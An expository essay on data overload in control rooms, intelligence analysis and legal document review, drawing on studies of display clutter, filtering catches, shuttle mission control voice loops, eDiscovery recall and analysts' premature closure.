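Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on chart design, wrote in 1990 that clutter and confusion are "failures of design, not attributes of information." Building on his argument, Woods and colleagues say a display is cluttered when people can perceive only separate marks instead of a small number of objects and their relations. They return to Wertheimer's view from his window, where he saw a house, trees and sky rather than 327 shades. Adding marks can therefore reduce clutter if the marks help people group what is on the screen. For example, headings and dividing lines in a table of 40 readings light more pixels, but they let an operator find the right pump before reading any numbers.

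This is compatible with Tufte's better-known advice to remove ink that conveys no data, as long as the remaining ink helps the reader. But it conflicts with density limits and with most image measures, which give a blank screen the best possible score. Dividing lines raise edge density whether they separate the pumps correctly or cut across them.

*Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter* (Wang and Gao, 2026) is one of the more direct tests of how organization affects search. In the study, 48 adults looked for a folder in images of a virtual office. The desks stood in a grid, in clusters or at random, and the researchers added 2, 7 or 15 irrelevant objects. Edge density and feature congestion rose with the number of objects but did not differ significantly between layouts. If these measures captured everything about clutter, the layouts should have been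 equally hard to search.

When the folder was black and blended in with the office, adding objects slowed people in every layout, but the proportional slowdown in the grid was about a third smaller than in the random layout. For example, if the extra objects had tripled search time in the random layout, they would have doubled it in the grid. The grid gave no such advantage for a red folder, which stood out. Layout had no significant effect on accuracy, which was about 82% overall.

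The grid did not consistently help people look at the folder sooner, but Wang and Gao argue that it made their later eye movements more efficient. In the most cluttered scenes, 47% of gaze shifts from an irrelevant object went to the folder when the layout was a grid, compared with 11% when it was random. Other gaze data are hard to reconcile. People in the random layout made more than six shifts on average before first reaching the folder, yet the average time to the first look at it, across all scenes, was under half a second. The search times are therefore safer evidence. The comparison of clutter scores used only 27 images, so it may also have missed real differences between the layouts.

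Wang and Gao rearranged objects but did not add any to help people organize the scene. The chart studies come closer to testing added marks, though they measured only rated complexity. In Ellemose and Elmqvist's model, charts with a sufficient legend and description were rated about 0.9 points out of 10 less complex. Charts with other annotations were rated 0.6 points more complex, perhaps because many of the annotations were specialist notes that lay viewers could not interpret. Chu and colleagues found that rated complexity was lowest when text took up about 8% to 16% of the image and rose again once text passed roughly a quarter. These are correlations, and charts with good legends may also be better designed in other ways.

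The evidence that organization matters is stronger than the evidence that extra marks help. To test properly whether extra marks help, researchers would have to add organizing marks to a display without changing the data, then measure both how quickly operators find a known item and whether they notice unexpected changes.

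## Why do filters and fixed priorities miss important data?

Deleting items can make a known target easier to find, but the designer must decide in advance what nobody will need. Woods and colleagues call such techniques *finesses* because they ease data overload by working around context sensitivity. The four they describe are showing less data, giving each item a fixed level of importance, using software to select what matters, and ranking text by word statistics. Each has at least one weakness, which they call a catch.

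They accept that a finesse can be a sensible response to a hard problem, since it may reduce the data to an amount that experienced people can manage. They also report that engineers had tried all four finesses in alarm systems with minimal success, but they give no failure rates.

### Showing less data

Designers can delete items or move them to secondary displays that the user can open when necessary. Woods and colleagues' main objection to deleting is the *context catch*, the problem that in some situations the missing items will be the ones that matter. For example, an analyst thinning out the files on Zaire before the civil war would have had good reason to drop the reports on Laurent Kabila's foreign ties.

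Moving data to secondary displays avoids this loss but creates the *keyhole catch*, because users must search several screens and combine what they find. Suppose a designer splits a crowded screen of 60 readings into four screens of 15. Each reading is then on a different screen from 45 of the other 59. If the designer doesn't know which readings belong together, an operator who wants to compare two of them will have to switch screens about three times in four.

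### Fixed levels of importance

Designers can also keep all the data but sort it into two or three levels of importance and make the top level the most conspicuous. Engineers can then use their knowledge to decide what matters in advance, when they have time to think, so the operator does not have to decide in an emergency. Jack Garman's list of Apollo alarms worked partly this way.

Context is a problem here too, because a single scale forces designers to compare very different kinds of data and to favor some situations over others. Woods and colleagues give no details of their nuclear scenario, in which a usually unimportant reading is critical, but a 1990 report by Woods, Pople and Roth, *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, describes a similar case.

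In the type of plant studied, tubes inside each steam generator carry radioactive water from the reactor. If a tube bursts, this water leaks into the steam side of the plant and sets off a radiation alarm there. The alarm is such a clear sign of a burst tube that crews in simulators diagnosed it in about a minute on average. In a harder version, a power failure just before the burst stopped steam from flowing past the radiation sensors, so the alarm did not sound. Six experienced crews took between 4.5 and 20 minutes to diagnose the burst in that version.

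The best remaining clue was that the water level in one steam generator kept rising although little or no water was being pumped in. Five crews eventually recognized the problem from this clue. By then, the level in the damaged generator differed from the others by 10% to 42% of the gauge's narrow scale, and the crews had overlooked large differences for some time.

A designer thinking of an ordinary burst tube would probably rank the radiation alarm above the water level. After the power failure, though, the alarm would have been silent, and the water level would have been the decisive reading. The experiment did not test a priority scheme, and a designer might have ranked the water level highly for other reasons. It does show how much the diagnostic value of a reading can change when something else fails.

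Woods and colleagues argue that people have to recognize that data might be relevant before they call it up. They are answering developers, who often say that users can always call up the less important data. The six crews could see the water levels and still took minutes to grasp what the levels meant.

### Software that decides what matters

Unlike a fixed scale, a software agent can recalculate what is important as conditions change, and it seems to take work away from people who are already overloaded. But the software needs a way to account for context, so the problem passes from the person to the machine. Someone also has to supervise the agent, as with cockpit automation, a difficulty Woods and colleagues call the *clumsy automation catch*.

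Engineers ran into the first difficulty in the mid-1980s, when they connected diagnostic programs directly to the sensors of working processes. Until then, people had chosen the significant findings and entered them. Now the programs applied their full reasoning to every change in the data and immediately bogged down. The engineers had to add software that picked out the changes worth diagnosing. This software needed a model of everything known to be affecting the process so that it could separate unexpected changes from expected ones.

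The program that Woods, Pople and Roth tested in 1990 worked on this principle. It simulated how operators reason in an emergency and received 188 plant measurements every ten seconds. A reactor's power output should fall after a shutdown, for example, so the program did not try to diagnose the fall. In one test, a simulated tube burst 80 seconds into the run. Ten seconds later, the program flagged that the reactor's cooling system was losing water slightly faster than the known outflow could explain.

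Two further runs showed how much this approach depends on the model. Both used the same plant data, from an accident that combined a power failure, a burst tube and a small leak in the pump seals. In one run, the model included the fact that a seal leak can cause only a moderate loss of water. The program found the seal leak, calculated that it could not explain the whole loss, and diagnosed the burst tube eight minutes into the run. In the other run, the researchers left this one fact out. The program then took the seal leak to explain the whole loss, never diagnosed the burst tube, and recommended opening valves that could have released radioactive steam.

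The researchers created this gap deliberately, to imitate an inexperienced operator, so the runs do not show how often such gaps occur in practice. They do show that software can handle context well when its model is adequate. An error caused by an inadequate model may be hard to spot, because the program has an explanation for all the data it has detected.

### Ranking text by its words

Software can rank reports and other documents by how often the user's search terms or related words appear in them. This is easy to set up and works on any subject, because the software does not need a model of what the documents describe.

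Words are an unreliable guide to meaning, however. "Ariane" is both a rocket and a given name, and ESA stands for the Environmental Services Association as well as the European Space Agency. One report may describe a rocket that "exploded" and another a rocket that "was destroyed." Even reports with identical wording can differ in importance. During the war in Zaire, many reports announced that a town had fallen to the rebels, and a word count would barely distinguish between them. But the fall of Kasindi showed that Ugandan forces had crossed the border, the fall of Lubumbashi put mineral resources at stake, and the fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could fight government troops effectively.

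Users also usually cannot see why the software ranked one document above another, a problem Woods and colleagues call the *lack of observability catch*. If the order seems wrong, users may feel they have to browse the whole list. Many prefer to sort by date or source, because they know what that order means.

Some programs instead draw a map that places similar documents close together. This leads to the *over-interpretation catch*, in which people read meaning into accidental features of the map. Two documents that differ in many respects may appear side by side because the software reduces many dimensions to two.

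Part of this criticism is out of date, since current language models can match "exploded" with "was destroyed." But to identify which town's fall matters, software still needs information about the war and about what the analyst is trying to find out. Most users still cannot see why one document ranks above another.

### Document review in lawsuits

Conditions for filtering are much better in litigation. Each side in a US lawsuit must hand over *responsive* documents, meaning those that answer the other side's requests. The requests are in writing and seldom change by the hour, and there is time to check the results. The collections can be huge. For example, one archive from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt contains 1.4 million documents.

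In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as responsive or not, and software learns from these labels to rank the rest. In a version called continuous active learning, the lawyers label the highest-ranked documents, the software updates the ranking, and the cycle repeats until few responsive documents turn up. The software still relies on statistics of the text, but the labels tie those statistics to what the lawyers mean by relevance. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that US courts accepted the practice more than a decade ago but that no authority has yet declared generative AI reasonable for the same decisions.

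*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites strong early results from a 2009 evaluation that used 569,034 emails. For a typical topic, only 0.6% of the emails were responsive, so a random selection would have had 0.6% precision. The reviews' precision ranged from 67.3%, with 86.5% recall, to 88.4%, with 69.2% recall.

In the newest study, published in June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP compared a generative AI tool with an active-learning tool on 45,004 of the Mallinckrodt documents. The test concerned compliance with legal obligations, so merely mentioning opioids did not make a document responsive. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that a team of 24 reviewers worked with the active-learning tool. An independent expert then judged 73 documents in a random sample of 1,000 to be responsive. The AI tool had found 64 of these, a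 recall of 87.7%, and the team had found 47, a recall of 64.4%. Precision was 28.6% for the AI tool and 39.2% for the team.

Cormack and Grossman object that the two recall figures measure different things. The team's figure counts only documents that both the software and the junior lawyers on the team selected, while the AI tool's figure involves no such second check. They recalculated recall for both tools under the same conditions:

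| Who makes the final decision | Generative AI tool | Active-learning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, from the software's selection | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software alone | 87.7% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the team had worked through 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, by the time it stopped. Cormack and Grossman consider this too costly to be realistic. But another older method performed about as well as the AI tool after learning from only 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels. Cormack and Grossman helped develop the older methods, so they have a stake in the comparison. The study also covers a single, heavily publicized legal matter, so its results may not apply to others.

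The table also shows how recall falls when people use filters in sequence. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. If the software passes on 97.2% of the responsive documents and the lawyers accept 66% of those, the final recall is about 0.972 × 0.66 = 64%. In an example from *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a keyword search with 70% recall, software with 80% and manual review with 75% together find only 42% of the relevant documents. Vendors who quote only the software's recall leave out the losses from the other steps.

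Even here, relevance is not completely stable. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers accepted. In an earlier study, one expert judged the same documents on two occasions. Of the documents he selected at least once, he selected 60% to 81% both times, depending on the category.

### Estimating what a filter missed

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a filter when few items are relevant. In the Redgrave sample, 7.3% of the documents were responsive, so a filter that discarded everything would have been 92.7% accurate while missing every responsive document. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for using language models to screen research literature, therefore advises reviewers to report how much relevant evidence they lose and to set a minimum recall before they start.

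To estimate the loss, reviewers can read a random sample of what the filter discarded. Suppose a filter finds 1,000 relevant documents and discards 90,000. Reviewers read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 3 are relevant.

- Relevant documents missed ≈ 90,000 × 3/1,500 = 180
- Recall ≈ 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 180) = 85%

With only three relevant documents in the sample, chance could easily have made the count higher or lower. If the filter had missed only 40 relevant documents, a sample of this size would include three or more of them about 3% of the time. If it had missed 530, the sample would include three or fewer about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the number missed is roughly 40 to 530, which corresponds to a recall of about 65% to 96%. If the reviewers had read 6,000 documents and found 12 relevant ones, the estimated recall would still be 85%, but the interval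 would narrow to about 76% to 91%.

The filter could have missed relevant documents even if the sample contained none. If it had missed 180, a random sample of 1,500 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The estimate also depends on the reviewers' judgment. If they overlook a third of the relevant documents in the sample, as the junior lawyers did by the expert's standard, the sample probably contained 4 or 5 rather than the 3 they found. The filter would then have missed about 270, for a recall of 79%.

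### When relevance changes after the check

Reviewers judge a sample by what seems relevant on the day they read it. Suppose the 90,000 discarded documents are reports about central Africa, 150 of them concern Kabila, and the reviewers check the sample before he becomes known. The sample will probably include two or three of these 150 reports. The reviewers will mark them irrelevant, which is correct for the questions they have at the time, and will estimate recall at 85%.

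After Kabila emerges as the rebel leader, all 150 reports become relevant. The filter has now missed about 330 documents, and its recall is 75%. For an analyst who wants to know about Kabila's past, recall may be close to zero, because the filter discarded reports about him as a group. A larger sample would not have helped, because the reviewers would have marked more reports about Kabila irrelevant.

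The reviewers can repeat the check with the new question in mind and retrain the filter, if they kept the discarded documents and realize that the question has changed. Lawyers have weeks or months to do this when a court allows new claims. A control-room crew would need more than two hours to check 1,500 discarded readings at five seconds each, but what is relevant may change within minutes. Engineers can test an alarm filter in advance on records of past accidents, but this shows only what it would miss in those accidents.

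## Why do the demands on operators rise when something goes wrong?

While a fault is spreading, the meaning of readings changes fastest and operators have the least time to interpret them. Woods and Patterson's (2000) escalation principle, described in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, is that the people supervising a process have more to think about and more people to deal with as trouble spreads. Poor tools do the most harm during this period because they add work when people are busiest.

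### How one fault multiplies the work

Suppose the weakening feedwater pump stops completely. Less water reaches the steam generators, so their levels fall. The generators then remove less heat from the reactor, and its cooling water becomes hotter and rises in pressure until the automatic protection system shuts the reactor down. The shutdown changes the readings for power, steam flow and the turbine. One broken pump has set off alarms for equipment that is working properly, as happened at Three Mile Island. Woods and Patterson call this a cascade, which follows the physical and functional connections between the parts of the process.

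The operators have to explain the new readings and separate the effects of the fault from those of the automation and of their own actions. If the water level keeps falling after they start the standby pump, they need to consider whether that pump has failed too, a pipe is leaking or a sensor is wrong. Meanwhile, they must keep the reactor cool and prepare in case their first plan does not work.

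Operators also have to involve more people. A specialist elsewhere may know how the pump usually fails, and the electricity grid's managers need to know that the plant has stopped producing power. Someone who is already busy has to brief everyone who joins. Some decisions have deadlines because the process will soon become irreversible. Responding too late or too hastily can make the next stage harder.

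Operators do all of this through an interface. Opening five screens to check the standby pump is a minor nuisance when the plant is running normally, but in an emergency it takes the operator's attention away from a plant that is changing by the second.

### A leak during a shuttle launch

Woods and Patterson's main example is the March 1996 launch of the space shuttle Atlantis on STS-76, a mission to the Russian space station Mir. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, describes how mission control in Houston divided the monitoring. About sixteen flight controllers sat in a front room and supported the flight director, who made the final decisions. Each controller was responsible for one part of the shuttle or its mission, such as the electrical systems, and relied on specialists in back rooms who watched that part in more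 detail.

Several minutes into the climb, a back-room specialist noticed that hydraulic fluid was dropping in one of the auxiliary power units, which drive the shuttle's hydraulic systems. He and the front-room controller for mechanical systems recognized a leak and had to decide at once whether it required aborting the ascent. They estimated the leak rate separately, compared figures, and put it at 0.3% to 0.6% per minute. The limit for an abort was 1%, so the shuttle could continue into orbit. They could decide quickly because the symptoms were clear and the limit had been worked out in advance, as had Jack Garman's list of Apollo alarms.

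During the rest of the ascent, the controllers told the flight director about the leak and planned what to do before the shuttle settled into orbit. They wanted both to protect the power units and to learn more about the leak, but these goals conflicted. They decided to change the order in which the astronauts would shut the units down, to get more diagnostic information. The astronauts then had to learn of the change.

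After that, more people became involved. Controllers of other affected systems wanted details, as did the engineers who had designed the power units. The mechanical systems controller at first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, so the other controllers had to estimate how a shorter mission would affect their own systems. Controllers and engineers held a series of meetings about the docking with Mir and the return to Earth, and some questions they had settled came up again. Two people had identified the leak almost immediately, but it now occupied much of mission control.

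This extra coordination had benefits. *Cooperative Advocacy* (Watts-Perotti and Woods, 2009) compares the STS-76 leak with the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up during reentry in 2003. During STS-76, groups with different expertise checked one another's reasoning, which reduced the risk of settling on one view too early. During Columbia's flight, managers treated a debris strike at launch as a side issue, and the groups involved were too fragmented to correct them. The comparison was made in hindsight, and the two missions may differ in many other ways. But it suggests that designers who simply try to minimize communication in an emergency may remove useful checks.

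### Following events by ear

The controllers kept the cost of coordination down with voice loops, which are audio channels that many people can listen to at once. Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods observed controllers for more than 130 hours, during parts of four missions and 27 simulations. Each controller usually listened to at least four loops:

- The Flight Director loop carried brief exchanges between the flight director and the front room.
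- The Air-to-Ground loop carried conversations with the astronauts.
- A support loop connected each front-room controller with the back room.
- A conference loop was available to controllers whose systems affected one another.

Controllers could speak on only one loop at a time, but they could turn each loop's volume up or down to suit what was happening.

Listening in on other teams' support loops saved work. When the mechanical systems controller announced the leak, many other controllers immediately began to monitor that team's support loop. They could start working out the effects of a shorter mission before anyone asked them to, and the mechanical team did not have to brief each of them. Controllers also listened to a colleague's support loop before calling, to judge whether the colleague was too busy to talk. A busy colleague could answer "Standby." During the discussion of the leak,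 the controller for the booster engines waited for a pause before giving a routine report.

Controllers also heard information that a specialist had already interpreted. The mechanical team discussed fluid readings on its support loop, but told the flight director only that there was a leak and what it meant for the mission. Shared screens would have shown every controller the readings, but each would have had to interpret an unfamiliar system. In one simulation, the mechanical systems controller saw an abrupt change in her data. She then heard the electrical controller report that a bus, a connection that distributes power, had failed, and this explained the change.

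Voice loops also have drawbacks. Every announcement adds to what everyone hears, so controllers kept the Flight Director loop for important matters. Listening to several conversations takes experience, because controllers must know what is normal to notice anything unusual. Patterson and colleagues' explanation of why the loops work is plausible and fits what the controllers told them. However, they did not compare teams with and without the loops, so they cannot say how much time the loops saved or how many errors they prevented.

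People who arrive after the trouble has started have not been listening from the beginning. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift changes, updates, and the on-call architecture in space shuttle mission control*, studied sixteen shift changes to learn how to bring such people up to date quickly. On-call mission controllers prepared by learning about the mission before anything went wrong, which shortened the briefing they would need.

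### Clumsy automation

Some automated systems reduce work in quiet periods and add to it in busy ones, although engineers often justify automation by saying that it reduces workload. In 1989, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener called such systems *clumsy automation*. Setting up a cockpit device, for example, is easy during a calm stretch of flight but a burden when plans change at short notice.

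Average workload can therefore be misleading. The table gives an invented example for an eight-hour shift.

| Part of the shift | Work without automation | Work with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven quiet hours | 20 minutes per hour | 10 minutes per hour |
| One busy hour | 55 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Whole shift | 195 minutes | 135 minutes |

The automation cuts total work by 31%, but the operator now has 65 minutes of work in the busy hour. Woods and Patterson report that people in this position cut back on communication, change how they work or stop using the device.

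These adaptations help explain why designers keep making the same mistake. Most days are routine, so designers mainly see their system working well. On the rare bad day, users may get by without the system, which hides the problem from designers. Woods and Patterson recommend testing systems on scenarios that begin as textbook cases and become more complicated.

### Explanations that came too late

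Expert systems, programs that diagnose problems using rules or other knowledge collected from specialists, caused a similar difficulty. Users were reluctant to accept a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it, so engineers made the programs explain their reasoning, all at once, after reaching an answer. Developers mostly tried this on problems that did not change while the program worked.

A diagnostic program's explanation can arrive at a bad time when the process is changing. Suppose the program takes three minutes to diagnose a failed pump and then lists ten steps of reasoning. By then the operator has started the standby pump and is watching to see whether the water level recovers. To use the explanation, the operator has to look away from the level and compare the ten steps with readings that have since changed. The program cannot detect that the operator is busy, so it cannot shorten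 or delay the message.

People who solve a problem together usually mention their reasons as they go along, so when one of them proposes a diagnosis, the others already know most of the reasons for it. The expert systems didn't prepare operators in this way, and operators often ignored the systems.

Woods and Patterson note that the nuclear industry had a similar experience earlier. In the early 1980s, it tried to automate fault diagnosis with simpler methods, but the systems needed human help to work and added to the data operators faced in an emergency. The industry abandoned the attempt. These cases do not separate the effects of bad timing from those of bad diagnosis. Operators may tolerate a late explanation from a program that is nearly always right, but they have less reason to do so when the program is likely to fail in unusual situations, where they most need help.

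### How strong is the evidence?

Woods and Patterson derived the escalation principle from real and simulated incidents they had observed. The shuttle leak is good evidence that demands grow, but weak evidence that poor tools do the most harm when demands are high, because the controllers' main coordination tool worked well. To support the claim about poor tools, Woods and Patterson rely on earlier studies of cockpits and operating rooms. They do not measure workload. The claim that more trouble brings more work also could not be refuted if researchers judged the trouble by how hard people were working.

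Even a minor fault can create a lot of work when its cause is uncertain. On another shuttle mission, STS-62, controllers saw unexpectedly high pressure in a fuel pump. Five attempts to deal with it gave surprising, contradictory results, and over several days the controllers and engineers came up with nineteen possible explanations. They finally decided that water in the fuel line had frozen and thawed, which barely affected the mission. Most of the work had come from uncertainty about the cause. Similarly, crews in the 1990 simulator study of burst steam generator tubes took much longer to diagnose a burst when the usual alarm was silent.

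The principle probably also applies to software. Technical teams from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX described breakdowns in their systems at a workshop, and SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* lists the effort of coordinating the response as one of the six themes that emerged. This is not independent support, because a team from Woods's university ran the workshop and summarized the themes.

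Bergström (2012), in *Escalation*, studied coordination more systematically. He and his colleagues put 16 teams in charge of a simulated cruise ship on a stormy night in the Atlantic. Each team had five to seven members and took part in two sessions of about three hours, in which events threatened to get out of control. The researchers identified four ways of working:

- Civil crisis managers tended to share everything and decide together. They struggled to set priorities once information came in quickly.
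- Teams with maritime experience left the important decisions to the captain, who became overloaded.
- Teams that knew little about either ships or crises kept to their assigned roles and shared little. They were slow to realize as a group how serious the situation was.
- Students of shipping and air traffic control agreed on goals and updated them as events unfolded. One member sorted incoming information, which left the leader free to oversee the whole.

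Bergström judged that teams using the last approach kept the most control. This supports the idea that collecting more data for everyone to share can make things worse during escalation. But the teams were not randomly assigned to approaches, so their backgrounds may explain some of the differences. Bergström also acknowledges that the assessments depended on the researchers' interpretation and that the method was not transparent enough to recommend for other studies.

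Bergström also criticizes Woods and Patterson for treating escalation as something that happens in the monitored process, outside the organization. In Swedish maternity wards, midwives manage normal births and call a physician when a birth is no longer normal. Bergström found that their decision to call depended partly on the time of day, the number of patients and which physician was on duty. Escalation may therefore begin earlier or later depending on how willing people are to interrupt one another. Woods and Patterson do say that people's responses affect how an incident develops, so he extends their account more than he contradicts it.

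The demands on airline crews escalate when several things fail at once. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, March 2026) analyzes such cases using simulator flights described in earlier papers. In one scenario, Boeing 747 crews had to abandon a landing, then deal with an autopilot fault and a bird strike that damaged three engines. Industry experts scored them on the share of expected actions they carried out. One crew acted quickly after the bird strike and turned back toward the runway early, leaving itself too little time. It scored 14% for managing the engines and 13% for the second approach. A crew that made time to evaluate each step scored 71% and 75%. This fits Woods and Patterson's warning that reacting too quickly can create trouble later.

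In the other scenario, Airbus A330 crews leaving Amsterdam had an overheating engine, then a lightning strike that disrupted the thrust controls, while a storm approached the airport. Four of the nine crews that Woltjer and colleagues compared diverted to Brussels without first trying to land at Amsterdam. In the five minutes after crews decided to cancel the flight, immediate actions made up 24% of activities for crews that landed in Brussels and 48% for crews that landed in Amsterdam. Some of the lower-scoring crews became stuck on short-term problems, such as managing the engines, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the bad weather surprised them.

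These results are suggestive, but the design makes a difference easier to find. For the Boeing scenario, the detailed comparison covers nine of the 12 crews, chosen because their scores were relatively high or low. For the Airbus scenario, the experts' six-point scale for anticipation included a point for not landing at Amsterdam. Without that point, the four crews that went straight to Brussels score 3 to 5 out of 5 and the other five score 2 or 3, so most of the gap remains. Woltjer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and caution that their measures of control and performance are not on comparable scales.

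If Woods and Patterson are right, two displays that work equally well on a quiet day may differ greatly in an emergency. Neither Bergström nor Woltjer and colleagues varied the display, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the crews' difficulty came from the tools.

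## What do analysts miss when they can read only part of the record?

People who cannot read everything read a sample, and their conclusions depend on which documents are in it. In the Ariane 501 experiment, Patterson and colleagues asked ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, for a short briefing on when the accident happened, why, and what its immediate effects were. The analysts could search about 2,000 documents by keyword, sort the results by date or relevance, and copy passages into a text editor. They thought aloud while two observers noted every search and every document opened, so their work can be followed step by step. The results cover eight analysts because the researchers excluded one who analyzed the wrong satellite failure and another who needed a printer.

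### How the analysts searched

All eight analysts began with a few keywords, mostly taken from the question, and most added more until the list of results seemed short enough to browse. The final lists contained 22 to 419 documents. Each analyst used titles and dates to choose 4 to 29 of these to open, and based the briefing mainly on one to four. Nobody opened more than about 1.5% of the database, and everyone missed some of the nine best documents.

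Nobody broadened a search either. Some analysts said that they should look for something more specific, or that they did not know what else the database contained, but they stayed with the list they had. They had a reason not to search again, because a new search erased their marks on documents and their arrangement of the windows.

Four of the analysts relied on at least one of the nine best documents, and four relied on none. The table gives the average for each group.

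| | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 10.5 years | 11 years |
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents read | 22 | 7 |
| Best documents opened, out of 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Accurate points in the briefing, out of 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Inaccurate points in the briefing | 0 | 1.5 |

Some of the published figures are inconsistent, though none of the discrepancies reverses the comparison. Patterson and colleagues report an average of 11 accurate points for the better group, but the individual scores average 9. They list the fifth analyst as opening two of the best documents in their table but six in their text, and the higher figure would raise that analyst's group average to 4. A fuller account, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), lists one inaccurate statement for the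 better group in one table and none in another.

Patterson and colleagues think that persistence best explains the difference. The analysts had three to four hours for the briefing, but nobody spent more than 96 minutes on it, so the deadline did not force anyone to stop. Several analysts treated the task as a minor request that deserved a quick answer, as they might have at work.

Titles and dates were a poor guide to quality, so reading more would have helped. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a short abstract with little information, while "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software," published four days later, was one of the nine best documents. The eighth analyst's search returned 194 documents, including eight of the nine best, but he opened 12, none of them among the nine.

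### How much can eight analysts show?

Patterson and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn against treating its statistics as confirmation. They ran nine tests on eight people. If nine independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. They also grouped the analysts afterward, according to which documents each had relied on. Anyone who opens more documents is more likely to come across a good one, so the link between opening more documents and relying on good ones is partly built into the comparison.

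Prior knowledge may explain some of the difference. Two analysts in the better group already knew that a software error had caused the accident. One of them searched for "software" and "guidance" and got seven of the nine best documents in only 66 results. The groups did not differ significantly in prior knowledge, but with four people in each, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Reading little did not always lead to mistakes, since the eighth analyst finished in 27 minutes and made no inaccurate statements.

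The observations of individual analysts are more informative than the averages because the researchers could trace an inaccurate statement back to what the analyst had read.

### Where the mistakes came from

Ariane 5's guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4 and could not store the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Both guidance units shut down and sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's computer treated as guidance data. The engine nozzles swiveled, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

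Some analysts filled gaps with assumptions that are usually right. One said insurance would cover the loss of the four Cluster research satellites on board. Satellite owners often buy insurance, but these satellites were uninsured.

The ninth analyst made a more serious mistake of this kind. The first document he opened, a 1997 report on the rocket's successful second launch, mentioned that a software failure had destroyed the first rocket. He was thinking about something else and glanced through it without comment. He then read an article from the day after the accident, which described nozzles swiveling and breaking off, and concluded that the cause was mechanical. Launch failures usually are mechanical, and investigators had not yet identified the software error when the article appeared.

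Other mistakes came from inaccurate reports. The sixth and seventh analysts read a technical article that wrongly attributed the swiveling to a reset of the guidance system. The seventh noticed that another report contradicted the article. He trusted that report because it was newer, was not a translation and came from a more authoritative source, but he remarked that the wrong explanation "sounds good." The sixth analyst also read an account that contradicted the article. By then he was trying to find out why tests had not caught the error, and he repeated the wrong explanation in his briefing.

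Outdated reports were the hardest to guard against. Just after the accident, reports that the Cluster program would end were accurate. A month later there was talk of rebuilding one satellite, and after seven months there was a plan to rebuild all four. The sixth analyst opened seven documents, none of which contained these updates, and said in his briefing that the program was over.

An analyst can catch a wrong assumption or an inaccurate report by looking for a second, independent source. This does not work for outdated information, because two careful reporters writing in the same week will agree, and later events may make both reports outdated. A harmless-looking search term can add to the problem. Three analysts included "1996," the year given in the question, in their searches, and only 14% to 27% of their results dated from after that year, compared with 33% to 44% for four other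 analysts.

The sixth analyst stopped because he judged from the remaining titles that "I won't come up with anything new." He was very confident because, he said, everybody agreed, but his briefing contained three inaccurate statements, more than anyone else's. When asked how confident they were, analysts mentioned the quality of their sources, how well those sources agreed and the steps they had taken to check, but none mentioned having looked for updates.

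### Lawyers who thought they had found most of it

People can also overestimate how much of the relevant material they have found, even when they search carefully and repeatedly. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied the defense team in a large corporate lawsuit as it searched almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers had said that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each issue, and they asked for further searches until they stated in writing that the results met that standard.

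To estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not retrieved. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, average precision was 79% but average recall was only 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one request reached the lawyers' standard. The true average recall was probably even lower, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents.

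The searches failed mainly because people had described the same things in different words. The lawyers wanted documents about an accident, but some writers called it an "event," a "situation" or a "difficulty," especially if they might have been to blame. For one technical subject, "trap correction," the researchers found four other names, one leading to the next. They stopped after a week because they had run out of time.

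Narrowing the search made the losses worse. In an example from Blair and Maron, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word that appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of a second word that appears in 60% of them.

- Recall expected from the first word alone = 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%
- Recall expected from the second word alone = 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%
- Recall expected if the search requires both = 0.42 × 0.30 = 12.6%

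With five required words and a probability of 70% at every step, the expected recall is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. These calculations illustrate how quickly required words can reduce recall, but they don't predict the results of real searches. They treat the words as independent, which is rarely true of words about the same event, and they cover a single search, whereas the lawyers ran several for each request.

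Like the fifth Ariane analyst, the lawyers did not suspect that they had missed anything, because most of what their searches returned was relevant. Blair and Maron add that people recognize important information much better than they recall it, so the lawyers could not list from memory what was missing. Even software that matches meanings as well as words does not by itself show users what they have not seen.

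### Premature closure in medical diagnosis

Physicians, too, settle on explanations before examining enough of the evidence, an error called premature closure. In 2005, Mark Graber and colleagues analyzed 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine. Mistakes in thinking contributed to 74% of them, and the most common of these mistakes was premature closure, in which the physician stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

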